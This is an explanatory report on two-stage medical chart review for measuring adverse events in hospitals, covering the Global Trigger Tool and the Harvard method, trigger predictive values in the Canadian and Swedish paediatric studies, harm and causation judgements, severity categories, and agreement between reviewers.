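# Two-stage chart review for adverse events: screening triggers, harm determination, and staged review of automated systems

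## What two-stage chart review is and why hospitals use it

Two-stage chart review is a method for measuring how often medical care injures hospital patients. Trained staff, usually nurses, search a sample of medical records for triggers, which are clues to possible injury, such as an order for an antidote, an abnormal laboratory result or an unplanned return to surgery. A physician then judges whether the patient was injured and whether care caused the injury. Hospitals use the results to track their rate of harm over time, and researchers have used the same procedure to estimate medical injury across a state. The usual alternatives are voluntary incident reports and computer searches of billing data. *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy* (Sharek, 2012), written by an advocate of triggers, reports that both alternatives cost less but miss most harm.

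### One trigger, two outcomes

The Global Trigger Tool (GTT) is a chart review method with more than 50 triggers, a time limit for each record and a physician's confirmation at the end. One trigger is an International Normalized Ratio (INR) above 6, for example in a patient taking warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The INR is a blood test result that shows how slowly blood clots. It is about 1 in a healthy person, and doctors who prescribe warfarin usually aim for 2 to 3. Griffin and Resar (2009) set out the method's rules in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, written for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit organisation.

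Some weeks after the patient goes home, a nurse reviewing a random sample of records finds the test result and ticks the trigger on a worksheet. Before recording any harm, she checks the progress notes and orders from the same days for bleeding, or for a fall in haemoglobin that called for a transfusion.

In one version of the record she finds both, along with a note that the bleeding kept the patient in hospital three days longer. A second reviewer reads the record independently and reaches the same conclusion. The two enter the event on a summary sheet, and a physician confirms that the warfarin contributed to the bleeding. The hospital counts one adverse event, in the severity category for temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay.

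In the other version, the doctors withheld a dose, the INR came down, and nobody noted any injury. The patient was in danger but unhurt, and Griffin and Resar do not count danger as harm. The trigger was a false alarm, so the reviewers record no event and the physician has nothing to confirm.

A flag can also be wrong when the injury is real but has another cause. Naloxone reverses the effect of opioids. PSNet's *Triggers and Trigger Tools* (2019), a primer funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends it as a trigger because a patient who needs naloxone on a ward may have received too much morphine. The drug also appears in the record of a patient who came in after a heroin overdose, but that is not an adverse event because treatment did not cause the overdose.

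### Harm and error

An adverse event is an injury that medical care, rather than the patient's underlying disease, caused or contributed to. "Harm" means the injury itself. An error is a failure in the process of care, whether or not it hurts anyone. *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991) described it as a mistake in performance or thought. Negligence is care that falls below the standard reasonably expected of a physician.

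Researchers define adverse events differently. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed records from 51 New York hospitals, counted an injury only if it prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991, *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*). Griffin and Resar require only an unintended physical injury that calls for extra monitoring or treatment. In one training case, they count two days of nausea after an operation, although the nausea did not substantially lengthen the stay.

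Definitions also differ on whether to count harm from care that a patient should have received but didn't. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, counts it, as did Brennan and colleagues. One of their examples is a man with rectal bleeding whose physician made only a limited examination and reassured him; 22 months later he was found to have colon cancer that had spread to the liver. Griffin and Resar exclude such omissions as far as possible. Under their rules, a stroke from bleeding in the brain during treatment with anticoagulants is an adverse event, but a stroke in a patient whose doctors failed to treat his high blood pressure is not. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore report different rates of harm from identical records.

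Harm and error only partly overlap. Leape and colleagues' reviewers identified an error behind 58 percent of adverse events and negligence behind 28 percent. One injury without negligence was a stroke during an angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels) that the patient needed and the doctors performed in the standard way. Griffin and Resar estimate that 90 to 95 percent of reported errors cause no harm.

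They favor counting harm because an injury is a clinical outcome that both clinicians and administrators take seriously, and because they expect a review of injuries to turn attention from individual blame to system design. They also tell reviewers not to ask whether an event was preventable. Medicine's ability to prevent harm changes from year to year, so a count that depended on preventability would change even if patients suffered the same amount of harm.

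Medical records also document harm better than error. An error without consequences may leave little trace in them, and Brennan and colleagues considered them a poor source of information on negligence that injures nobody. Their physicians also agreed more closely about injury than about fault. Researchers often measure such agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In a repeat review at two hospitals, kappa was 0.61 for the presence of an adverse event and 0.24 for negligence.

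Counting only injuries misses errors that happen to cause no harm, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, even though the same error could injure the next patient. Griffin and Resar therefore want hospitals to keep collecting error reports alongside the GTT.

### Why there are two stages

Hospitals screen records first so that physicians do not have to read every one in full. PSNet explains that complete review is laborious and expensive, even with electronic records. Most of the effort would also go on patients who were not injured by their care. Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7 percent of hospitalisations involved an adverse event. Griffin and Resar report that hospitals using the GTT, which defines adverse events more broadly, find at least one in roughly 30 to 35 percent of admissions.

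Two-stage review puts the cheaper step first. In the Harvard method, nurses and medical-records analysts checked each record against 18 criteria, and two physicians independently reviewed any record that met at least one. The screen ruled out 22,378 of the 30,195 records. For the rest, the physicians made what this report calls the harm determination: whether an injury occurred, whether care caused it, and how severe it was.

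In the GTT, by contrast, two primary reviewers look for triggers and also form a view about harm. The physician normally sees only their summary sheet but can consult the record if questions arise. For every ten records, Griffin and Resar allow at least three hours for each primary reviewer and about 30 minutes for the physician.

These arrangements affect what it means to flag a record. The Swedish study *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* compared the Harvard method with the GTT. Nurses noted every criterion or trigger but forwarded a record only if they thought it pointed to a potential adverse event. Physicians will probably confirm a larger share of these records than of records that merely contain a trigger, because the nurses have already set aside many false alarms.

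However a hospital divides the work, missing an injury at the screening stage is worse than flagging a record that contains none. A physician can reject a wrongly flagged record with little time lost, but a record the nurse passes over never reaches a physician, so any injury in it goes uncounted. The GTT reduces this problem slightly because its reviewers also count adverse events they find without a trigger, though only in the pages they read.

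### Measuring the screen

We can define the usual measures with an invented example. A hospital samples 100 records, 20 of which contain an adverse event, and the screen flags 40 of the 100.

| | Adverse event | No adverse event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

- Prevalence is the share of all records that contain an adverse event: 20 of 100, or 20 percent.
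- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of records with an adverse event that the screen flags: 16 of 20, or 80 percent.
- Specificity is the share of records without an adverse event that the screen leaves unflagged: 56 of 80, or 70 percent.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged records that contain an adverse event: 16 of 40, or 40 percent.
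- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged records that contain none: 56 of 60, or 93 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that the screen flags: 24 of 80, or 30 percent. It equals 1 minus specificity.
- The forwarding rate is the share of all records that go on to the second stage: 40 of 100, or 40 percent.

People often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong, which is a different quantity. In the example, 24 of the 40 flags are wrong, so that share is 60 percent, or 1 minus PPV. The false-positive rate divides the same 24 records by all harmless records instead of all flagged records, which gives 30 percent. A manager who hears of a 30 percent false-positive rate and concludes that 70 percent of flags are sound will expect the physicians to confirm 28 of the 40 records, but they will confirm only 16.

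The two quantities also behave differently when adverse events are less common. Suppose the hospital applies the same screen, with the same sensitivity and specificity, to 100 records of which only 10 contain an adverse event. It flags 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 without one. The false-positive rate is still 30 percent, but PPV has fallen from 40 percent to 23 percent (8 of 35). *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) notes that predictive values depend on prevalence as well as on sensitivity and specificity. A PPV from a surgical ward with many complications is therefore a poor guide to the PPV of the same triggers among low-risk patients.

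The physicians' reviews fill in only the top row of the table, which shows that 16 of the 40 flagged records involved harm. That is enough to calculate the PPV. To estimate the bottom row, the hospital also has to review a screen-negative sample, a random selection of unflagged records, in full. Without that sample, the hospital in the example reports 16 records with harm when there are 20, so its total is a fifth too low even if all 16 are correct.

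The naloxone trigger has the same trade-off between positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity. According to PSNet, most naloxone flags on a ward probably mark real and preventable events, so the trigger's PPV should be high. Its sensitivity to opioid harm is low because many patients who receive somewhat too much morphine never become ill enough to need naloxone.

### From the Harvard study to the Global Trigger Tool

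Triggers are older than both methods. Griffin and Resar trace the idea to Jick's 1974 article on drug safety and credit Classen with refining it into electronic triggers that ran on a hospital's information system.

The Harvard study of 1991 grew out of a dispute over malpractice law. Claims and damages had risen, states were changing their rules, and there was little evidence on how many patients had been injured by poor care. Brennan and colleagues wanted an estimate for the whole of New York State, so they needed criteria to narrow down a very large number of records. PSNet describes these criteria (death, readmission, an unexpected return to the operating room) as "fairly blunt," and nobody expected most of the flagged cases to be adverse events. Other studies still adopted the design. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a systematic review from 2008, covered eight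 studies with 74,485 records, and in all eight, physicians reviewed records after nurses had screened them.

IHI wanted instead to give hospitals a measure that was practical to repeat every few weeks, so they could tell whether they were becoming safer. It began with harm from drugs. In one passage, Griffin and Resar date IHI's first triggers for manual review to 1999. In another, they attribute the drug-event tool to a group that IHI convened in May 2000 to design a medication system ten times safer than existing ones. Trigger lists for intensive care and other areas followed, and in late 2003 IHI combined the lists into the GTT. The GTT includes both broad triggers, such as a call for the rapid response team, and narrow ones, such as a very low blood glucose.

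In the second edition, published in 2009, Griffin and Resar dropped some triggers that had proved of little use, mostly surgical ones, and added several for childbirth. They assured hospitals that they could continue their existing data series because the GTT measures adverse events, not triggers. That is true only if the changes to the list have little effect on what reviewers find. Dropping a trigger reduces the tool's sensitivity only if that trigger sometimes led reviewers to an event.

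The GTT has since become the more common of the two methods in published research. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues collected 100 studies from 37 countries, of which 75 used the GTT and 15 used the Harvard method. Many of the research teams had translated the GTT or changed its triggers to suit their hospitals.

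## Building the screen and running the first review

The GTT uses closed records, meaning that the patient has left hospital or died and the discharge summary and diagnostic coding are complete. The hospital draws ten at random every two weeks. Hospitals with more staff can review up to 40 a month, but Griffin and Resar see little benefit beyond that. The patient must be at least 18 and must have been formally admitted for at least 24 hours. The sample excludes psychiatric and rehabilitation patients because the tool has no triggers for them. Readmission within 30 days is itself a trigger, and reviewers need to know whether it happened, so the discharge must be more than 30 days old and a December review uses October's discharges.

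Every record should have the same chance of selection. Griffin and Resar suggest taking every tenth name on a list of discharges, as long as the list includes deaths, or choosing a random number from 1 to 9 and taking ten records whose number ends in it. (The random-digit method has a small flaw: a record number ending in 0 can never come up.)

If 30 percent of all admissions involve an adverse event, about 90 percent of ten-record samples will contain between one and five affected records, so a hospital's measured rate could jump from 10 to 50 percent by chance. For this reason, Griffin and Resar tell hospitals to collect at least 12 samples before drawing any conclusion, and they report that experienced hospitals recommend 24.

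### Twenty minutes with a record

Two reviewers, preferably experienced nurses, separately review all ten records. The triggers are grouped into six modules. The reviewers apply the Cares module (general care) and the Medication module to every patient, and use the others only when they are relevant. For example, the Intensive Care module is for patients who spent time in an intensive care unit.

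The reviewers read the parts of a record in a set order rather than from front to back. They start with the discharge codes, which may already name an infection or a complication. They then read the discharge summary, the list of drugs given, the laboratory results and the prescribers' orders, followed by the operative record, the nursing notes and the physicians' progress notes. They look at anything else, such as emergency department notes, only if time remains.

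When a trigger leads a reviewer to an injury, as in the warfarin example, she writes a short description beside the tick on her worksheet and adds a letter for its severity. She records any injury she finds without a trigger under "Other" and writes questions for her colleague or the physician on the back of the sheet. The two reviewers settle any differences before they fill in the summary sheet.

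Reviewers spend at most 20 minutes on each record, whatever its length. An experienced reviewer needs 10 to 15 minutes on average, and Griffin and Resar believe that anyone who takes longer has usually started reading the record instead of searching it. They introduced the limit because reviewers in the first tests tended to pick thin, easy records, which made the sample no longer random. With the limit, a thick record takes no longer to review than a thin one. But reviewers will probably not finish the record of a long stay, and they will miss some of the injuries in it.

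### Why the GTT tolerates misses

The time limit is only one reason reviewers miss adverse events. Griffin and Resar estimate that a reviewer working alone catches about 75 percent of them, so they want two reviewers. The trigger list is also deliberately incomplete, because a list that covered every possible injury would be too long to use. For example, it omits protamine, a drug that reverses the blood thinner heparin. Still, Griffin and Resar expect experienced reviewers to find nearly every event above the mildest category if the record is short enough to finish in 20 minutes.

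They accept the misses because they designed the GTT to show whether a hospital's rate of harm is changing, and an incomplete count can show that. The rate a hospital observes is the true rate multiplied by the share of events its reviewers find. Suppose the true rate falls from 40 to 30 events per 100 admissions and the reviewers find 75 percent throughout. The observed rate then falls from 30 to 22.5, which is also a drop of a quarter. But if the reviewers improve over the same period until they find every event, the observed rate stays at 30 even though harm has fallen.

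The argument therefore holds only if the share of missed events stays constant, which Griffin and Resar write that they assume. They advise hospitals to keep the same reviewers for at least a year, and they warn against comparing one hospital with another because reviewers differ in skill. At Missouri Baptist Medical Center, one of their examples, the rate fell from more than 90 adverse events per 1,000 patient days in 2004 to 29.1 in 2005. The same clinicians reviewed charts throughout, so new reviewers can't explain the drop, but those clinicians may have become stricter about what counts as a minor injury.

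Resar went further at an expert meeting in 2008. In the proceedings, *Triggers and Targeted Injury Detection Systems (TIDS) Expert Panel Meeting* (2009), published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), he calls the sensitivity and specificity of the triggers secondary. He thinks it matters more that triggers are easy to find and evaluate, and that there are not too many of them. One reason he gives is that about 20 percent of the harm found with the GTT has no trigger attached, because reviewers notice it in the discharge codes or while paging through the chart. That is a larger share than the manual suggests when it describes such finds as happening "occasionally".

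Nebeker, Stoddard and Rosen take the opposite position in the same AHRQ volume, arguing that nobody can rely on a trigger system to estimate a rate without first estimating the system's sensitivity or accuracy. They are plainly right about the true level of harm. Resar has a better case for trends, but a hospital can only know that its trigger system's sensitivity is stable if it has measured that sensitivity more than once.

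### The two trigger lists

The Harvard method has 18 criteria, a shorter and broader list than the GTT's 53 triggers, and later studies have adapted it. *Design of a prospective cohort study to assess ethnic inequalities* (van Rosse, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2012) sets out in full a Dutch version with 16 criteria. The table puts some of these beside the GTT's triggers.

| GTT module | Number of triggers | Examples | Similar criteria in the Dutch list |
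|---|---|---|---|
| Cares | 15 | Fall, pressure ulcer, transfusion, readmission within 30 days | Unplanned readmission, hospital-acquired infection, cardiac or respiratory arrest |
| Medication | 13 | INR above 6, blood glucose below 50 mg/dl, naloxone | Adverse drug reaction |
| Surgical | 11 | Return to surgery, death during or after an operation | Unplanned return to the operating room, unplanned removal or injury of an organ |
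| Intensive Care | 4 | Onset of pneumonia, readmission to intensive care | Unplanned transfer to intensive care |
| Perinatal | 8 | Severe tear during birth, blood loss above 500 ml in a vaginal delivery | None specific to childbirth |
| Emergency Department | 2 | Return within 48 hours, more than six hours in the department | None specific to the department |

The lists differ most on drugs. The GTT has a dozen triggers for drug injury, many of which are test results or drug orders that nurses can look up. The Dutch list has one entry, "adverse drug reaction", so nurses have to recognise the reaction themselves. The Dutch list also includes inappropriate discharge and documented dissatisfaction with care, neither of which is a GTT trigger.

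### Blunt and specific triggers

A specific trigger, such as giving naloxone or a very low blood glucose, points to one kind of injury, while a blunt trigger, such as death, readmission or a return to surgery, indicates only that the patient did poorly.

General triggers should be more sensitive. A return to surgery, for example, can reveal a haemorrhage, an infection or a forgotten sponge, as well as complications that nobody thought to list. But patients also die or return to hospital because of their disease, so triggers such as death and readmission produce false alarms, which lower the PPV. Specific triggers should produce fewer false alarms, but each finds only one kind of injury, so a screen that relies on them needs many. Shimada and colleagues, writing in the AHRQ proceedings, consider general triggers suited to hospitals that want to know what kinds of harm occur, and specific triggers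 suited to staff who want to intervene for a particular patient.

Actual PPVs do not follow this pattern closely, as a Canadian test of 47 triggers in children's hospitals shows.

### The Canadian paediatric list

Matlow, Cronin and colleagues, in *Description of the development and validation of the Canadian Paediatric Trigger Tool*, started from five existing lists of triggers. They removed duplicates and added triggers their group recommended, which gave them 94. They scored each one for risk, frequency and how easily a reviewer could detect it. Specialists in paediatric safety then cut the list to 47 in a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate items over several rounds until they agree. In a pilot at three hospitals in Alberta, two nurses applied the 47 triggers to the same 120 charts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

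For the main test, nurses at six academic children's hospitals searched 591 charts for triggers, and physicians who could not see the nurses' results reviewed the same charts for adverse events. The physicians read the unflagged charts too, so Matlow and colleagues could measure sensitivity as well as PPV. The nurses flagged 361 charts, including 78 of the 89 with an adverse event, for a sensitivity of 88 percent, a specificity of 44 percent and a PPV of 22 percent. Nine of the 11 missed charts would have fitted a catch-all trigger for "any other undesirable outcome", so most misses came from nurses not using a trigger they had, and a longer list would not have helped much.

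The study's narrow definition of an adverse event, much like the Harvard study's, also lowered the PPV. Physicians found some kind of injury in 180 charts, but only 89 met the definition. Some flags counted as false alarms must therefore have marked real but lesser injuries.

An unplanned return to surgery had a PPV of 78 percent and unexpected death 80 percent, compared with 25 percent for low blood glucose and zero for naloxone. The surgery and death triggers are blunt, but they include the words "unplanned" and "unexpected", and a nurse who decides whether a death was expected has already ruled out many false alarms. The naloxone result contradicts PSNet's expectation that most naloxone flags on a ward mark real events. The definition of an adverse event may be part of the reason, because it would exclude a child who recovers within the hour without disability or a longer hospital stay.

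A trigger's PPV means little until one compares it with the prevalence of adverse events in the same charts, which was 15 percent here. One of the 47 triggers was a pathology report that came back normal or unrelated to the diagnosis. Its PPV was also 15 percent, so a nurse would have done as well by picking charts at random. The comparison is more exact in odds. The odds of an adverse event in any chart were 89 to 502, or 0.18. In charts with a return to surgery they were 78 to 22, or 3.5, which is 20 times as high. For low glucose they were about twice as high. (The calculation assumes that each chart counts once for each trigger.)

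Matlow and colleagues then removed eight triggers for low PPV, all at 25 percent or less. Besides naloxone, low glucose and the pathology report, these were:

- a low white blood cell count
- diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, for an allergic reaction
- drugs against nausea
- inappropriate discharge
- insertion of a central or arterial line during surgery

They say they removed triggers with a ratio of false to true positives above 0.7, but they kept many that exceeded it. A PPV of 50 percent gives a ratio of 1, and many of the triggers they kept had a lower PPV. They also removed three triggers that no nurse had ticked and merged two about readmission, which left 35.

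### The Swedish paediatric list

Unbeck, Lindemalm and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool*, began with a deliberately broad set of 88 triggers drawn from more than 20 existing tools and put through their own Delphi round. Four nurse-physician pairs tested the list on 600 admissions to a children's hospital. The nurses found triggers 3,598 times, in 417 of the records.

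The PPVs were often far lower than in Canada. The table compares eight triggers that appear on both lists, though their wording and cut-off values differ slightly.

| Trigger | PPV, Matlow and colleagues | What they did | PPV, Unbeck and colleagues | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to surgery | 78% | Kept | 50% | Kept |
| Cardiac or respiratory arrest | 63% | Kept | 14% | Merged with failing vital signs |
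| Sharp fall in haemoglobin | 49% | Kept | 3% | Removed |
| Transfusion | 43% | Kept | 5% | Removed |
| Vitamin K | 29% | Kept | 7% | Merged into a general drug trigger |
| Readmission | 26% | Merged with a similar trigger | 23% | Kept |
| Low blood glucose | 25% | Removed | 8% | Kept, with a stricter definition |
| Naloxone | 0% | Removed | 50% (1 of 2) | Merged into a general drug trigger |

Much of the gap comes from how triggers were counted. The Swedish nurses recorded a trigger every time it occurred, so a child who received five transfusions after one haemorrhage added five flags. The physicians linked only one of those flags to the adverse event, which made the PPV for that child 20 percent even though the trigger had correctly flagged a real injury. Transfusions occurred 400 times in 72 patients. Across all triggers, the PPV was 23 percent by occurrence but 49 percent by record (204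 of 417). Unbeck and colleagues concede that the nurses and physicians should have counted in the same way.

Ten triggers had a PPV of 100 percent, including pressure ulcers and urinary retention, which are injuries in themselves. Under the Swedish manual, urinary retention counted as an adverse event whenever the bladder held more than a set volume, unless the child had arrived with it for reasons unrelated to earlier treatment. A perfect PPV is expected when the trigger and the event have almost the same definition, so it is not evidence that the trigger works well as a clue.

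Unbeck and colleagues cut the list to 29 triggers. They removed those that had a low PPV, an unclear definition or little relevance to children, and merged 11 drug triggers into one. They dropped transfusion and the fall in haemoglobin because they expected other triggers, such as reoperation, to detect the same injuries. Low glucose in a newborn now counted only if it occurred more than once. They also added three triggers, including weight loss.

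Neither team tested its final list on new records. The Canadian team measured its 88 percent sensitivity with 47 triggers and then cut the list to 35, and the shorter list cannot be more sensitive than the full one. Unbeck and colleagues checked on paper that each old trigger had a counterpart among the final 29, but this does not show that nurses would find the same events with the new list.

### When to keep a trigger with a low PPV

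A team could prune triggers more simply by setting a fixed threshold, such as a PPV of 20 percent, or one confirmed event for every five flags. That threshold would remove only four triggers based on the Canadian results but more than 30 based on the Swedish results, including cardiac arrest, which had a PPV of 63 percent in Canada. A threshold therefore makes sense only after a team has decided how to count repeated triggers and which injuries qualify. It also has to suit the prevalence of harm, since a PPV of 20 percent is barely better than chance in a ward where 15 percent of patients are harmed but very good in one where 2 percent are.

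PPV also doesn't measure how many records with harm a hospital would miss if it dropped a trigger. Dropping transfusion, for example, lowers sensitivity only if some records with harm have no other trigger. A team can count these records, but neither paediatric study reports the count.

Some weak triggers are worth keeping for the kind of harm they find. Matlow and colleagues kept surgery on the wrong site or wrong patient, although it never came up in their sample, because it is always an adverse event when it occurs. Such a rare trigger also adds almost no work. Unbeck and colleagues kept pain, which had a PPV of 26 percent, because they considered it an important aspect of children's care, and they tried to reduce false alarms by clarifying the definition. Even a very low PPV can be useful when the alternative is reading records at random. In the AHRQ proceedings, Singh and Thomas describe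 two triggers for missed diagnoses, with PPVs of 16 and 10 percent, and report that both did much better than random review.

The time needed to check each trigger also matters. A nurse can usually find out in a minute why a patient received naloxone, but checking a readmission may require opening a second record. A false alarm takes up physician time only if the nurse passes it on.

### Nurses who judge as well as flag

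In van Rosse and colleagues' Dutch protocol, which follows the Harvard study, the nurse forwards every record that contains a trigger. In the Swedish paediatric study, the nurse also judged whether each trigger pointed to a possible adverse event. Of the 417 records with a trigger, the nurses held back 121 and forwarded 296. The physicians confirmed harm in 204, which is 69 percent of the records they received but 49 percent of those with a trigger. Anyone comparing PPVs across studies needs to know which of these two percentages each study reports.

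Letting nurses judge which charts to forward saves physicians time, but the nurses can miss adverse events. We can estimate how many from the Canadian results, because the nurses there recorded whether they saw harm and the physicians reviewed every chart regardless. The second row of this table shows what the results would have been if the nurses had forwarded only the charts in which they saw harm.

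| Rule for forwarding | Charts forwarded | With an adverse event | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any trigger | 361 | 78 | 22% | 88% |
| Nurse saw harm | 149 | 55 | 37% | 62% |

The physicians would have read less than half as many charts, but they would not have seen 34 of the 89 charts with an adverse event. Agreement between nurses and physicians was poor in this study (kappa 0.34), so other hospitals may miss fewer of these charts.

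The loss was probably smaller in Sweden, where Unbeck and colleagues told nurses to forward anything unclear. Two nurses independently reviewed every tenth record, and they disagreed about whether to forward 15 of these 60. After discussion, the physicians found no adverse event in eight of the 15 and one minor event in each of the other seven, any of which a nurse working alone could have failed to forward.

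## Deciding whether care caused harm

A reviewer who receives a flagged record answers up to four questions in order. Was the patient injured? Did medical care cause the injury or contribute to it? How severe was it? Could better care have prevented it? If the answer to either of the first two is no, there is no adverse event and the review ends. GTT reviewers stop after the third question, while researchers who follow the Harvard method usually also ask about prevention or negligence.

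### Was the patient injured?

Griffin and Resar tell reviewers to take the patient's point of view and ask whether they would be happy if the event happened to them. If not, there was probably harm. That test alone would count almost anything unpleasant as harm, so they also require the injury to be physical, which excludes psychological harm, and unintended, which excludes a scar from an operation.

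An abnormal test result is not in itself an injury, as in the warfarin example. A sponge left in the body counts as an injury if the patient needs another procedure to remove it, but not if the surgeon removes it without reoperating or doing further damage.

Vomiting is harder to classify. Griffin and Resar usually don't count one or two episodes as harm, even if the patient needed treatment, but they do count vomiting that keeps a patient from eating or slows recovery. They let each hospital's team set the exact threshold during training, so two careful teams can disagree about whether the same patient was harmed.

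### Did care cause the injury?

Hospital patients are already ill, and illness causes many of the same injuries as treatment. Reviewers therefore consider whether the injury came soon after the treatment, whether the treatment is known to cause it, and whether the disease explains it equally well. In studies in the Harvard tradition, reviewers commonly record their judgment of whether treatment caused the injury on a six-point scale.

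| Score | Evidence that care caused the injury |
|---|---|
| 1 | Virtually none |
| 2 | Slight to modest |
| 3 | Not quite likely: a close call, but less than 50 percent |
| 4 | More likely than not: a close call, but more than 50 percent |
| 5 | Strong |
| 6 | Virtually certain |

Researchers usually count a case as an adverse event if it scores 4 or more. Because they keep the scores, they can recount with a stricter or looser cut-off to see how much the rate depends on borderline cases.

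The GTT has no such scale. Its reviewers decide yes or no, and care need only have contributed to the injury. Griffin and Resar settle some common situations in advance. They always count a cardiac arrest during an operation as an adverse event, and they usually count a blood clot that forms in a leg vein during the stay, even if staff took every appropriate precaution. A cardiac arrest caused by a sudden arrhythmia in a patient with cardiac disease may not be one. These presumptions should help reviewers agree, but they replace some of the judgement about the individual patient.

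### How severe was it?

Griffin and Resar took their severity categories from an American index of medication errors. They dropped categories A to D, which describe errors that do no harm, and kept the other five.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | Dizziness from low blood glucose, treated with glucose |
| F | Temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay | Bleeding on warfarin that delays discharge |
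| G | Permanent harm | Lasting paralysis after a stroke during a procedure |
| H | Harm that required intervention to sustain life | Respiratory arrest from an opioid, treated with a ventilator |
| I | Death to which care contributed | Fatal haemorrhage after an operation |

Permanent harm can be category G even if it didn't lengthen the patient's stay, because an injury doesn't have to meet the earlier categories first. Reviewers have the most trouble with category H, because almost any untreated infection could eventually kill. Experienced reviewers limit it to treatment that the patient must receive within about an hour to survive, such as a few hours on a ventilator after an opioid overdose, and exclude treatment such as an antibiotic for an infected wound.

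### Could better care have prevented it?

Researchers often score preventability on the same six-point scale, from virtually no evidence that the injury was preventable to virtual certainty that it was, and again count a score of 4 or more as a yes. The reviewer has to judge what other care the staff could have given and whether the patient would then have escaped injury. An injury can be preventable without negligence, as when a pharmacist might have caught a drug interaction that a reasonably careful physician would miss.

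*Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) pooled 54 studies of adult inpatients. Among the studies that rated preventability, the preventable share of adverse events ranged from 7 to 93 percent. The pooled figure was 63 percent, but the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, was 17 to 93 percent. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between hospitals. Even so, a hospital can learn little about its own patients from the pooled figure.

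### Two borderline cases

In an invented case, a patient with diabetes receives his usual insulin while fasting for a scan. His blood glucose falls to 44 mg/dL. A nurse notes that he is shaky and lethargic and gives him orange juice, and an hour later he is well.

He had symptoms and needed treatment, so GTT reviewers would call this an injury. Insulin given to a fasting patient is an obvious cause, so the causation score is 6. The harm was temporary, so the severity is E, and a reviewer might score preventability at 5 because the staff knew about the scan. Yet this is not an adverse event under the Harvard definition, however certain the cause, because the man went home on time and without a disability.

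The second patient has severe chronic lung disease and comes in with worsening breathlessness. She also has a broken rib and receives morphine for it. Forty minutes later she stops breathing, and she spends two days on a ventilator before recovering. Griffin and Resar use a similar case to distinguish harm caused by care from the effects of disease. Respiratory arrest is an adverse event if over-sedation caused it, but not if it resulted from the natural progression of the lung disease.

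The timing suggests that morphine caused the arrest, but the carbon dioxide in her blood had been rising since the morning, before she had any. One physician decides that the morphine probably triggered the arrest and scores causation at 4. Another thinks that she would probably have stopped breathing anyway and scores it at 3. They hardly disagree about the evidence, but the first records a category H event and the second records no event. A GTT reviewer might count the event more readily, because morphine could have contributed to the arrest without being its main cause.

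### How the definition changes the count

Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues report that studies found adverse events in 2.9 to 28.0 percent of admissions with the original Harvard method and in 7.2 to 35.1 percent with the original GTT. Higher rates are expected with the GTT because its definition includes cases like that of the man with low blood glucose. But the two ranges mostly overlap, so a rate of 20 percent could come from either method.

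The patients and hospitals also differed. The lowest Harvard figure comes from 14,700 records at 28 American hospitals, and the highest from 200 records at a single Japanese teaching hospital. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues attribute the GTT's higher rates to its longer list of triggers, which may also contribute. Applying both methods to the same records removes the differences between patients but not between trigger lists.

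The Canadian paediatric study isolates the effect of the definition better, because it used the same charts and physicians throughout. Its narrow definition alone excluded about half of the charts in which the physicians had found an injury.

Eggenschwiler and colleagues found a difference of similar size between studies. Samples reviewed under a definition like the GTT's had 29.0 adverse events per 100 admissions, compared with 55.3 under wider definitions. But only five samples used a wider definition, and the researchers could not adjust for other differences, such as patients' age.

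They also point out that GTT reviewers count every event a patient suffers, while the Harvard method counts only the most severe. Counting every event raises the number of events per 100 admissions but not the percentage of admissions with harm, because a patient with three events is still one admission. In one Swiss study in their analysis, reviewers found 140 events per 100 admissions, although only 60 percent of patients had any. The difference in counting therefore can't help explain, as they suggest it does, why reviews of Harvard-type studies report harm in a smaller percentage of admissions.

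The count of adverse events also depends on the period that the definition covers. Griffin and Resar include harm from earlier care that is already present on arrival, because they want to measure what patients experience. They put such cases at under 10 percent of the total, but these can still affect a trend. At Missouri Baptist Medical Center, the rate rose from 20.5 adverse events per 1,000 patient days in 2007 to 31 in 2008. The increase came from events before admission, but the total alone could have made the hospital itself seem more dangerous.

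### How well reviewers agree

Reviewers with a kappa of 0.5 may agree on well over half the records, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 records and each finds an adverse event in 20. Both find an event in the same 12 records, and each finds one in eight records where the other finds none. They also agree that the remaining 72 contain no event, for a total of 84 agreements. If each had picked 20 records at random, they would have agreed on about 68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

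A kappa of 0.5 can go with 84 percent agreement, mostly on admissions where neither reviewer found harm. The reported rate of harm then depends heavily on how the hospital combines the two reviews. A hospital that counts only the events both reviewers found would report harm in 12 percent of admissions, while one that counts events found by either reviewer would report 28 percent.

*The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates* (Thomas, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2002) reports three independent reviews of 500 records from Utah and Colorado, using the Harvard method. The estimated rates varied substantially with how confident the reviewers had to be and how many had to agree. According to Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues, the estimates in this study ranged from 12.8 to 19.0 percent.

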